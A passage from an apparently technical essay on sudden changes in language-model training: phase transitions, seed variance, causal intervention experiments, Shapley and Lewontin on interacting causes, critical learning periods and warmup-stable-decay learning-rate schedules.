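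Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and about 600 steps (which they also call epochs). At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and correct words began to appear at more regular intervals. The loss curves showed no corresponding transition.

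This is weak evidence for a phase change. Its main strength is the agreement between five seeds, and the linear axis removes one way the plot could mislead. But all the measures come from the same samples of text, so they are not independent. They also depend on marking each word right or wrong. A three-letter word needs three correct characters, so steady improvement in predicting characters could make longer words appear fairly quickly while the loss stayed smooth.

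The timing of the transition is also imprecise. Hong and Hong date it from the shape of their curves. They label step 300 as still approaching the transition in one set of graphs, and the count of different correct words accelerates from step 250 to step 400, a quarter of the whole run. Their evidence would be more convincing if they fitted both a smooth curve and a curve with a break, and tested whether the break improved the fit by more than chance would.

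### Abrupt learning inside a smooth curve

Some jumps still appear under a continuous measure. Barez and colleagues describe a measure that subtracts the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th, which isolates how much the model gains from the extra context. This difference changes abruptly in a narrow window of training, while the total loss shows only a small bump. All-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the abrupt change, because the losses at both tokens are continuous. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and leave open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

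They also warn against relying on the slope of the total loss to detect transitions. Most transitions are too small to visibly change the slope, so a steady slope doesn't rule out a transition. Measuring a particular ability at every checkpoint shows more detail, but only for the abilities someone thought to measure.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to find abrupt learning without naming the ability first. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in two ways, by example and by direction of movement. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each weight. At intervals during the run, the researchers find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and they keep those along which movement lowers the loss over the run as a whole. Then, for each example and each direction, they calculate

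change in loss ≈ slope of the example's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction + a correction for curvature

Adding these changes up over time gives every example a separate loss curve for each direction. A clustering program then groups examples with similarly shaped curves. The idea is that examples improving together along one direction probably depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, which requires carrying a 1 to the next column. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions, and at most 51 per cent of any group involved a carry. When they used POLCA, the highest share was 97 per cent. Total loss levelled off at about step 1,000. After that point, 36 per cent of the POLCA groups had what the researchers call a hidden breakthrough,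 while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

In a second model, trained on Wikipedia, they kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The carrying result is good evidence that a total can hide a distinct skill. The 36 per cent is harder to interpret. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The figure is therefore based on when groups changed, and the evidence that they changed abruptly comes from the plotted curves. Each curve shows only one direction. When the researchers plotted the ordinary loss for the same groups, the changes were much less visible, so the model's predictions may have improved gradually.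 The method needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how the total loss could be smooth even if abrupt learning is common. They suppose that a model learns separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that some quanta are useful far more often than others. If these frequencies follow a power law, the total loss can follow one too.

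Suppose each token of text depends on a single skill, and the share of tokens that depend on skill number k is 1/(k(k + 1)), so the first skill accounts for a half of tokens, the second for a sixth, and the third for a twelfth. The model learns the skills in order, each one all at once. After n skills, the share of tokens it still cannot handle is 1/(n + 1), which is 10 per cent after 9 skills and 1 per cent after 99. Learning the hundredth skill lowers this share by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice on the curve. But on a test that needs only that skill, the model would go from failing every question to answering them all correctly.

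The same account explains why some tests show jumps and others don't. A test will improve sharply if it depends on one quantum, or on several that the model learns close together, and gradually if the model learns its quanta far apart. Michaud and colleagues caution, however, that a smooth underlying process may be the simpler explanation for the gradual improvement typical of language models.

The shape of a curve doesn't show whether its parts change smoothly or suddenly, so a researcher has to measure the parts separately. In the 50-token example, the score jumps although its parts change smoothly, and sudden changes in the parts can also combine into a smooth curve.

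### Runs that differ only by chance

A sudden change may also be specific to one run rather than a result of the training recipe. *PolyPythias* covers ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained for 143,000 steps. Models of every size began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, and runs of the same size mostly finished with similar accuracy. The exceptions were two 410-million-parameter runs in which the loss spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. Someone who had trained only one of those two might have blamed the architecture or the training data, even though the other eight runs with the same architecture and data did not collapse.

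The hidden Markov model behind the study's five states put these two runs on their unusual path well before their scores fell. The method helps find moments that deserve a closer look, but the researchers set the number of states, and it will divide even a gradual drift into segments. A boundary between two states therefore doesn't by itself show that a change was sudden. The method also gave little warning in practice, since the researchers needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from its states.

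With only ten seeds, it is hard to see the full range of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. In one experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed and one that did well. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose much more gradually.

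A jump in score between two model sizes may therefore reflect only a higher chance that a training run succeeds. Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score zero. If the chance of success rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the average score rises from 18 to 63 per cent, although no model scores near either figure. A laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see zero and then 90, and may conclude that the larger size made the ability possible, even though some models of the smaller size would also have it.

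All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the two clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller model size than one would infer from most single runs. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer.

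For a more realistic test, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They did this 80 times and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When the share was above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored about 25 per cent or more. A model three times as large reached that level with an MMLU share of only 10 per cent.

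The loss on these questions also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster at p < 0.001. The loss on ordinary text formed one. But the experiment mostly tests whether a model learns the format of an exam, and all 80 copies shared nearly all their earlier training, so it doesn't measure how much luck affects the full pretraining of a large model. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in small models they trained from scratch on English grammar. In one setting, most six-layer models turned statements into questions correctly every time, while a few followed the wrong rule every time.

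### Checks before looking for a cause

In the invented run, the loss falls from 3.31 to 3.12 between steps 30,000 and 31,000. A developer could make the following checks before trying to explain the drop.

1. Use a continuous measure. The loss already is one. If the reported jump were in arithmetic scores, the developer would also track the probability that the model gives to each correct digit.
2. Compare the speed with what came before. Over the previous 20,000 steps, the loss fell by about 0.015 per 1,000 steps, so this drop is about 13 times as fast. It should stand out on a linear axis as well as a logarithmic one.
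3. Test both checkpoints on the same large set of held-out text, with the same settings, and report the margin of error. If the drop disappears, an unusual run of training documents probably caused it.
4. Fill in the missing checkpoints. The developer can return to the last one before the drop, repeat the training with the same data order, and save the model every few steps.
5. Break the loss down by type of text. A drop that comes entirely from tables of figures is a narrower event than the total suggests, and probably a sharper one.
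6. Train again with other seeds and plot each run separately. If ten runs jump at ten different times, their average will slope gently and hide every jump.

The last check, repeating the training run with ten different seeds, is the most expensive. Even if all ten runs show the drop, the recipe could still fail to produce it up to a quarter of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten complete runs of the larger Olmo 3 model would cost more than $27 million, so at that size a developer will usually have to test the seeds on a smaller model and accept that the larger one may behave differently.

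## Experiments that separate one cause from another

Once a developer has established that a drop in loss is real, they can look for possible causes in the training log, but they need an experiment to find out whether the drop would have happened without them.

### What counts as an intervention

A barometer usually falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to discuss the common-sense idea that one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. Philosophers call a change of the right kind an intervention. James Woodward's four conditions for an intervention carry over easily to training, for example when a developer suspects that a cut in the learning rate made the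 loss drop.

1. The experimenter alone decides whether and when the cut happens.
2. The experimenter's action affects the loss only through the learning rate. If making the cut means restarting the run, and the restart also erases the optimiser's record of recent gradients, the restart could be responsible. Drug trials have the same problem when patients recover because of a placebo effect.
3. The decision to cut does not depend on anything else that affects the loss. Some schedules cut the rate automatically when the loss stops improving, so whatever made the loss level off might also explain what it did next.
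4. The other causes of the loss, such as the data and the batch size, stay as they were.

The effect of the cut is then a difference between two outcomes:

effect = loss(cut, B) − loss(no cut, B)

B stands for everything else about the run, including what the model has already learned. The same cut may have a different effect at step 5,000 or in a larger model, so an experiment measures the effect for only one B.

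### From coincidence to controlled comparison

The easiest test is to check the log for events near the change. Suppose engineers replaced a faulty processor at step 29,900 of the invented run, just before the loss fell from 3.31 to 3.12. The timing is only weak evidence that the repair caused the drop, because large runs have many repairs, restarts and changes of data file. If the log lists 50 such events over 100,000 steps, up to half the run lies within 500 steps of one, so an unrelated drop could easily occur near one. If the log shows no event near the drop, the cause is less likely to be the kind of event it records acting immediately, but it could still be a setting chosen before the run or an earlier event with a delayed effect.

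A developer who suspects that the training data caused a sudden drop in loss on held-out text can load a checkpoint from elsewhere in the run, say step 20,000, and train it on the batches that the original model received between steps 30,000 and 31,000. If the loss drops again, those batches can produce the drop at more than one stage of learning, although the learning rate could also explain it if the replay used the original rate from those steps. If the loss doesn't drop, the batches are not enough by themselves. They may still be part of the cause, because the model at step 20,000 may not yet have learned enough to benefit from them. Google's developers used a replay to investigate sudden rises in loss in PaLM, a large language model.

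Moving the suspected event gives better evidence about timing. The developer could postpone the learning-rate cut in the invented run from step 80,000 to step 90,000. If the drop moves too, either the cut or something that always accompanies it determines when the drop happens. Coincidence becomes unlikely if the drop follows the cut to several different steps. If the drop stays at step 80,000, the cut does not determine its timing. The result can also be mixed. If the developer makes the cut at step 60,000 instead and the drop comes only at step 66,000, the drop may require the cut, but the model probably had to learn something else first.

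Removing the event shows whether the drop depends on it. If the loss no longer drops, the event was necessary in that run, though perhaps not sufficient. If the loss still drops, the event was not necessary, but it may have caused the original drop, because another cause can produce a drop when the first is missing. For example, a model trained without worked arithmetic examples might learn the same skill from textbooks.

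To test whether something causes a sudden change, researchers have to remove it during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that disabling a component of a finished model can at best show that the finished model needs it, not that the model needed it to learn. Researchers studying attention heads have therefore held components fixed during training or built them in from the start, and those studying delayed generalisation have varied the weight decay.

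When a developer moves or removes an event, the new run may also differ from the original in unintended ways, such as running on other machines or including an extra restart. A forked run, such as the earlier one at step 79,000, controls for this because both branches go through the same restart. If the drop appears only in the branch with the cut, the cut is the obvious explanation.

The main alternative explanation is chance, since two branches can drift apart even if the developer treats them identically. Running more branches makes chance easier to rule out. Suppose the developer runs five with the cut and five without, each with its own data order, and the loss drops in all five with the cut and in none of the others. If the cut had no effect, the probability of the five drops landing in those five branches would be 1 in 252.

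If the loss drops in every branch, the factor was not needed after the checkpoint, but it may have contributed to the drop before then. For example, turning off weight decay at step 29,000 does not undo its effects over the first 29,000 steps.

A fork also tests only one model's history. To test whether the result holds for the training recipe, the developer has to retrain from the beginning with several seeds. The strongest version repeats the intervention for each seed, for example with ten pairs of runs where each pair shares a seed and only one run gets the cut. If the drop appears in all ten runs with the cut and in none of the others, an accident of one seed cannot explain it, and the main remaining doubt is whether the result would hold for another architecture, size or dataset. If the drop appears in only some of the runs with the cut, the cut's effect depends on chance features of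 the run.

Changing only the seed is less informative, because agreement between seeds does not single out one part of the recipe. Disagreement can also be hard to interpret. The fifty runs of *PolyPythias* vary the starting weights and the composition of the batches together, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Holding the seed fixed does not solve the problem when researchers compare model sizes. Zhao and colleagues held it fixed across sizes and easily found some seeds that gave a sudden jump and others that gave a smooth rise.

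### How far branches drift apart by chance

The number of branches a developer needs depends on how sensitive the run still is to chance. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this for networks that classify images. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂:

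W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from one network to the other. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two networks at its ends. If the barrier was below 2 percentage points, Frankle and colleagues considered both networks to have reached the same low-error region and called the network stable from step k.

| Network | Images | Stable after |
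|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% of training |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues forked the networks at the very start, the blends did no better than guessing for every network except LeNet. Late forks looked stable, and this does not appear to be because the copies had less time to separate. When the researchers gave the copies of two networks a full-length training run after the fork, whatever the value of k, the results were indistinguishable.

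The percentages come from errors on test images. When stability was measured on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any fork point tested.

Different data orders are a fairly large disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same data order and other random elements, and altered one copy slightly at the fork. Changing a single weight sent the copies to different regions if it was done early in training, but not later. A longer learning-rate warm-up and wider or shallower networks reduced this early sensitivity, but nothing they tried eliminated it.

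An early fork with one branch per condition is weak evidence, even if the two branches share all their data, because any intervention alters the weights, and almost any alteration that early puts the run on a new path. Later forks are safer, but they can still be unreliable. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, but that in some cases further pretraining made a language model less stable.

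The barrier also doesn't measure the ability a developer may care about. Two networks can lie in separate regions and perform equally well, and Barez and colleagues caution that two networks with no barrier between them may still work by different mechanisms. Researchers investigating a jump in arithmetic therefore have to test arithmetic in every branch.

### The same change at different times

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether a temporary fault in the data does permanent damage. They modelled the experiment on cataracts in infancy, which can impair sight for life if surgeons remove them too late. Early in training, they blurred every image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on clear images for another 160 epochs (passes through the dataset). If the blur lasted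 beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network did not fully recover, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear images.

Every network had the same 160 epochs of clear images at the end, so a shortage of good data is not the explanation. Achille and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate, in case the falling rate in the original had become too low for a late recovery. The critical period was longer but still there.

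The experiments also varied when the blur began. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. Blur that started much later did little or no harm. A developer who tested blur only late in training would wrongly conclude that it is always harmless.

The damage also depended on the kind of fault. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the images. Achille and colleagues infer that blur is worse because the network wrongly learns from it that images have no fine detail.

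*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) trained a network on input from two sensors and blurred one of them only early in training. The network made permanently less use of that sensor, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

The blur is an engineered cause of the damage, and the period of vulnerability is emergent because nobody scheduled it. The evidence that this period exists is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Achille and colleagues connect it to the network's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Fisher information rises and then falls during training, and the network's sensitivity to blur follows it closely. But this shows only that the two change together over time, which is the weakest evidence on the list. Testing whether Fisher information causes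 the vulnerability would require intervening on it directly.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, apply the same thinking to individual pieces of training data. Standard data attribution gives each training example a single score for its influence on a given behaviour. Lee and colleagues calculate a separate score at each checkpoint. They make many small random variations of the model's weights and record how the losses on two examples, i and j, change together:

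influence of i on j = −covariance(loss on i, loss on j)

If the two losses rise and fall together, the score is negative, and giving more weight to i should lower the loss on j.

The first test used a very small network that learns the properties of plants and animals. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it is learning the first distinction, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow".

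The scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by retraining. Leaving out one example for the whole run gave a similar pattern of help and harm over time. They also left examples out for short periods, and the effect was largest when the period coincided with the peak in the score.

Their most relevant experiment concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking back to its earlier occurrence. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps. In each experimental run, they multiplied the contribution of repeated patterns to the loss by four, but only for one window of 500 steps. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order. (Lee and colleagues describe five such runs but list six windows.)

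| Window with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed late, or failed to form stably |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time |
| Steps 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

Induction heads formed at around step 7,000 without any extra weight and as early as step 5,000 with it. Giving the same extra weight to the same kind of data therefore slowed or sped up the change, depending on when the model received it. The influence scores of the unmodified run matched this order, falling slowly for about 2,000 steps and then much faster.

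Single runs are too little evidence for Lee and colleagues' claim that the differences are due strictly to timing, even though everything else was identical. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that any early alteration could change how a run develops, so one delayed run might be due to chance. The orderly progression from delay to acceleration makes chance an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but several seeds per window would be better evidence. Giving repeated patterns extra weight also reduces the relative weight of everything else, so a comparison run that gave extra weight to some other kind of token would show whether the early harm is specific to repetition.

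Still, the result casts doubt on judging a set of examples by how much it contributed to an ability over the whole run. If the examples hinder the ability early and help it later, the two effects can cancel and leave a score near zero.

### Two causes that work together

Suppose a model's accuracy on an arithmetic test jumps from 10 to 80 per cent between two versions, after the developers added worked solutions to the training data and doubled the number of parameters. To separate the effects of these changes, they train models with neither change, each change alone, and both.

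| | Original size | Doubled size (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original data** | 10% | 15% |
| **Worked solutions added (A)** | 12% | 80% |

Alone, A adds 2 points and B adds 5. If the effects simply added up, the model with both would score 17 per cent. It scores 80, and the difference is the interaction:

80 − (10 + 2 + 5) = 63 points

How much of the gain is credited to A now depends on which change comes first. Adding the solutions first raises accuracy by 2 points, from 10 to 12, and doubling the model's size then raises it by 68, to 80. Doubling the size first raises accuracy by 5 points, from 10 to 15, and adding the solutions then raises it by 65, to 80. From the same four models, a team that added the solutions first will probably conclude that scale produced the ability, while a team that doubled the size first will probably conclude that the data did.

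Shapley averaging, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a popular way to settle such disputes. It takes each factor's gain in every possible order and averages them:

- A: (2 + 65) / 2 = 33.5 points
- B: (5 + 68) / 2 = 36.5 points

The shares add up to the full 70-point gain and don't favor either team's order. But no model in the table improved by 33.5 points when it received the worked solutions. That number is A's separate effect of 2 points plus half the interaction, which is split equally by convention.

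The shares also depend on how people count the factors. Suppose A consists of two changes, new solutions and a new way of formatting them, which do nothing unless the developers make both. Three factors now split the 63-point interaction, so each gets 21 points. B's share falls from 36.5 to 26 and the two halves of A get 44 together, so A now has a larger share than B, although the four accuracies are the same.

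Geneticists have had the same argument. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), first published in 1974, criticizes attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense as a way to decide who did more. It makes no more sense to assign some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment, or to divide the 63 points between their causes.

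Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation in height across a population instead of the height of one person. Lewontin replied that the answer then depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. The result of a survey of language models would likewise depend on which models it included. If all of them had been trained on worked solutions, size would explain all the variation between 12 and 80 per cent, and the data would explain none. In a survey of models trained without the solutions, doubling the size would add only 5 points.

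*Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's argument, discusses whether such an analysis should use a uniform mix of genes and environments, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. Shapley averaging involves a similar choice, because it gives equal weight to every order, even those in which no one would develop a model.

Lewontin allowed an exception for effects that add up, where each factor contributes the same amount whatever the other is doing. If the model with both changes had scored 17 per cent, A would have added 2 points in either order, and there would be no need for an average. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, also accepts that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population, even though it makes no sense to favour either in a single case.

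All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate an interaction. If each answer has ten tokens and the model gets each token right independently, the four accuracies correspond to 79.4, 80.9, 82.7 and 97.8 per cent of tokens correct. Measured per token, the interaction is about 74 per cent of the total gain, down from 90 per cent, so most of the improvement still requires both changes.

Lewontin wanted to know the outcome for every combination of genes and environment, which biologists call the norm of reaction. The table of four accuracies is a small version of this. It shows that the worked solutions barely help at the original size but add 65 points at the larger one, which is far more useful to a developer deciding what to do next than a share of 33.5 points.

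### Why developers seldom run the full set

Cost is the first obstacle. Ten branches of the invented run from step 79,000 to step 82,000 would take 30,000 steps, or 30 per cent of a full run. Forking saves money only for factors that can be changed partway through a run. Ten pairs of complete runs would take twenty times the computation of the original. Factorial experiments grow even faster, because each extra factor doubles the number of combinations. Five factors give 32 combinations, and running each with five seeds takes 160 runs. At the $2.75 million that Olmo 3's developers estimated for their larger model, 160 runs would cost $440 million.

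Researchers therefore use small models. *PolyPythias*, for example, stops at 410 million parameters. It mentions that another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different starting weights but had not released the checkpoints. The risk is that processes a small model leaves out may become important at full size, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in a discussion of earthquake simulations. Someone who had tested only LeNet among Frankle and colleagues' networks, for instance, would have concluded that the order of the data makes little difference from the first step onward, but for ResNet-50 it mattered for a fifth of the run.

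Some interventions affect more than their target. Chen and colleagues discouraged a language model from forming grammatical attention patterns early in training, then lifted the restriction at different times. The model performed worst when they lifted it during another abrupt change. A poor result after an intervention may therefore be due to when the intervention ended rather than to the absence of what the researchers suppressed.

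Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing some people's personal information from the training set could make a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. A comparison run that deletes the same amount of unrelated text would help separate the effect of deleting personal information from the effect of deleting any text.

Outsiders' biggest obstacle is often not knowing what to remove from training. Barez and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are substantially harder to fine-tune than comparable ones, but OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training procedure responsible. Outside researchers can continue training from the released weights, but they can't go back to an earlier checkpoint and leave out a step that OpenAI has not described.

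## Changes caused by the training schedule and the optimiser

Developers plan some sudden changes, and these are the easiest to trace because the schedule sets when the learning rate will fall, when the training data will change and when the context window will grow. Other changes, such as a sudden rise in the loss, are unexpected but often turn out to depend on the optimiser.

### The drop when the learning rate falls

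Under the usual cosine schedule, a developer has to fix the length of the run at the start, because the learning rate should reach its minimum just as training ends. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, a report on a family of small language models, proposed a schedule that avoids this. They called it warmup-stable-decay. If the peak rate is η, the warm-up lasts W steps and the decay begins at step T, the learning rate at step s is

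- (s/W)η during the warm-up, when s < W
- η during the stable part, when W < s < T
- f(s − T)η during the decay, where f is a fraction that shrinks as training goes on

Hu and colleagues trained their 2.4-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.01 for about a trillion tokens, then halved the rate every 5,000 steps.

During the stable part of the schedule, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a cosine run. Once the decay begins, the loss drops quickly and finishes level with that of a cosine run of the same length, or slightly below it. In tests on a model with 36 million parameters, a decay lasting 10 per cent of the run was enough to get the full benefit, but 2.5 per cent was too short. Since both schedules end at about the same loss, the drop is sudden because of the shape of the schedule. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually, so it causes no sudden drop.

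It is less obvious why the loss falls when the steps get smaller. Hu and colleagues found that the weights changed a lot before the decay, with little effect on the loss. During the decay, the weights changed much less, but the loss fell faster. They also recorded the gradient at every step of a 200-million-parameter run. As soon as the decay began, successive gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, so the steps added up instead of cancelling out.

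### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. The model's weights are a position in the valley, and the height is the loss. Because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, a high learning rate keeps the model bouncing between the valley's sides while it slowly moves downstream. A lower rate lets it settle near the river.

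Their simplest example has two weights:

L = γx²/2 − y

Here x is the distance from the river and y is the distance travelled downstream. The slope in the y direction is always the same, so each step moves the model downstream by η, wherever it is on the valley side. Noise in the gradient keeps x from settling at zero. For a more general valley, Wen and colleagues prove that, on average,

loss ≈ loss at the river + constant × ησ²

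where σ² is the variance of the noise. A high rate therefore makes faster progress downstream but adds to the loss, and a cut removes most of the added loss quickly.

In the invented run, the loss fell by 0.14 when the developer cut the learning rate to a tenth at step 80,000. If the loss added by the learning rate is proportional to that rate, and we ignore progress downstream during those 1,000 steps, the added loss was about 0.16 before the cut. Halving the rate would then have lowered the loss by about 0.08. A developer could check this by training another branch from the same checkpoint at half the rate.

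The proof assumes a straight river and noise that only pushes the model sideways, and Wen and colleagues offer the picture as a conjecture about real pretraining. To test it, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at a constant learning rate and blended the weights from the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two, as expected if they lay on opposite sides of a valley. Starting again from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, they lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. The loss fell smoothly along the line between the weights at the start and end of that decay, as expected if the decay moved the model down one side of the valley.

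This is good evidence that a high learning rate keeps the model bouncing around a point of lower loss. It is weaker evidence that the loss surface is shaped like a river valley, since averaging two noisy positions in an ordinary bowl would also produce a dip in the loss.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep sides come from text that is hard to predict. They invented a language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and showed that the steepness of the loss for a city, at its minimum, equals

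1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of its names)

If 99 per cent of a city's residents are called Ken, this is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, it is 0.9, or 45 times as steep. A high learning rate works for the first city, where the model only has to become more confident, but makes the model overshoot in the second, where it has to get ten probabilities right.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about these residents, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. Decay helped more in cities with less predictable names, though the correlation was moderate (0.388). In the predictable cities, the average loss was slightly worse with decay. If ordinary text behaves the same way, a sharp drop in loss during decay mostly reflects better calibration on uncertain words rather than new knowledge.

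### Moving the decay

The timing of the drop is easy to test by starting the decay at different points. Hu and colleagues started decays from checkpoints in the stable phase of the 36-million-parameter model's training, after 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, and the loss dropped each time. Wen and colleagues decayed the learning rate three times in a single run, with the decays ending at 50 billion, 100 billion and 200 billion tokens, and returned it to its peak after each of the first two. Across four model sizes, the loss at the end of each decay was within 0.006 of the loss from a separate cosine run designed to end at that point.

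The learning-rate decay is an engineered cause of the drop's timing, but it does not fully explain the final loss. On the river-valley account, a later decay reaches a lower loss because the model has had longer to travel downstream, and this progress does not show in the loss until the learning rate falls.

The effect also depends on whether the loss has just spiked. Wen and colleagues started one decay immediately after a spike in the loss of a 100-million-parameter model. The final loss was 0.02 higher than in a run whose decay started earlier. This gap was more than three times the largest gap from the cosine runs. They recommend waiting for the loss to recover, or going back to a checkpoint before the spike.

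A similar drop can occur while the learning rate stays constant. The loss of MiniCPM's 1.2-billion-parameter model fell abruptly during the stable part of training, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a planned increase in batch size from 2 million to 4 million tokens. In the formula above, doubling the batch size halves the variance of the noise, which has the same effect on the added loss as halving the learning rate.

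### New data at the same moment

Developers often change the training data when they lower the learning rate. For the released MiniCPM models, Hu and colleagues added selected high-quality text, school textbooks, exam questions and instruction data at the start of the decay. Any improvement at that point could come from the new data, the lower rate or both.

To measure the effect of the new data, the researchers ran the learning-rate decay with and without it, starting from the same checkpoint. They then fine-tuned both versions on the same kind of instruction data. The scores are percentages.

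| Test | 2.4B, old data | 2.4B, new data | 1.2B, old data | 1.2B, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 40.0 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 49.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge, in English) | 44.6 | 50.9 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.7 | 42.3 | 34.2 | 31.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 |

Both versions of each model went through a decay, so the decay alone cannot explain the gap between them. The gap was also not simply due to the old-data version having too little instruction data. When Hu and colleagues doubled the later fine-tuning of the smaller model to 12 billion tokens, its C-Eval score rose only from 40.9 to 41.2. On GSM8K, the new data raised the larger model's score by 14.6 points but lowered the smaller one's by 2.4. Each condition was run only once, so it is hard to know how much of that difference is chance.

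Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should begin specialising a model at the start of the decay. Their results support adding the new data before fine-tuning, but don't show that the decay is the best time to add it. Testing that would take two more runs at a constant learning rate, one with the new data and one without. If the new data helped just as much there, its benefit would not depend on the decay.

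### Verifying statements at a long-context checkpoint

Olmo 3's public checkpoints show what can change over the later stages of training. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, asking about each in six ways. They used 100 pretraining checkpoints spaced about 14,000 steps apart, plus one from the end of mid-training, one from the end of context extension and three from later training.

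A fact counted as known in a given format if the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6. A format counted as having emerged once at least a quarter of the facts were known in it.

| Format | First checkpoint at which it emerged |
|---|---|
| Continuing a sentence, or filling in a blank | Step 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | Step 85,000 |
| Choosing the right answer from four | Step 99,000 |
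| Choosing the wrong answer from two | Step 868,000 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | End of context extension |

The model could therefore name the capital of France early in pretraining, but could not reliably judge statements such as "The capital city of France is Paris" until it had gone through two more stages.

Elhelo and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the model's answers came from the format of the question. They fitted a statistical model with separate effects for the fact, the format, the combination of the two and the exact wording.

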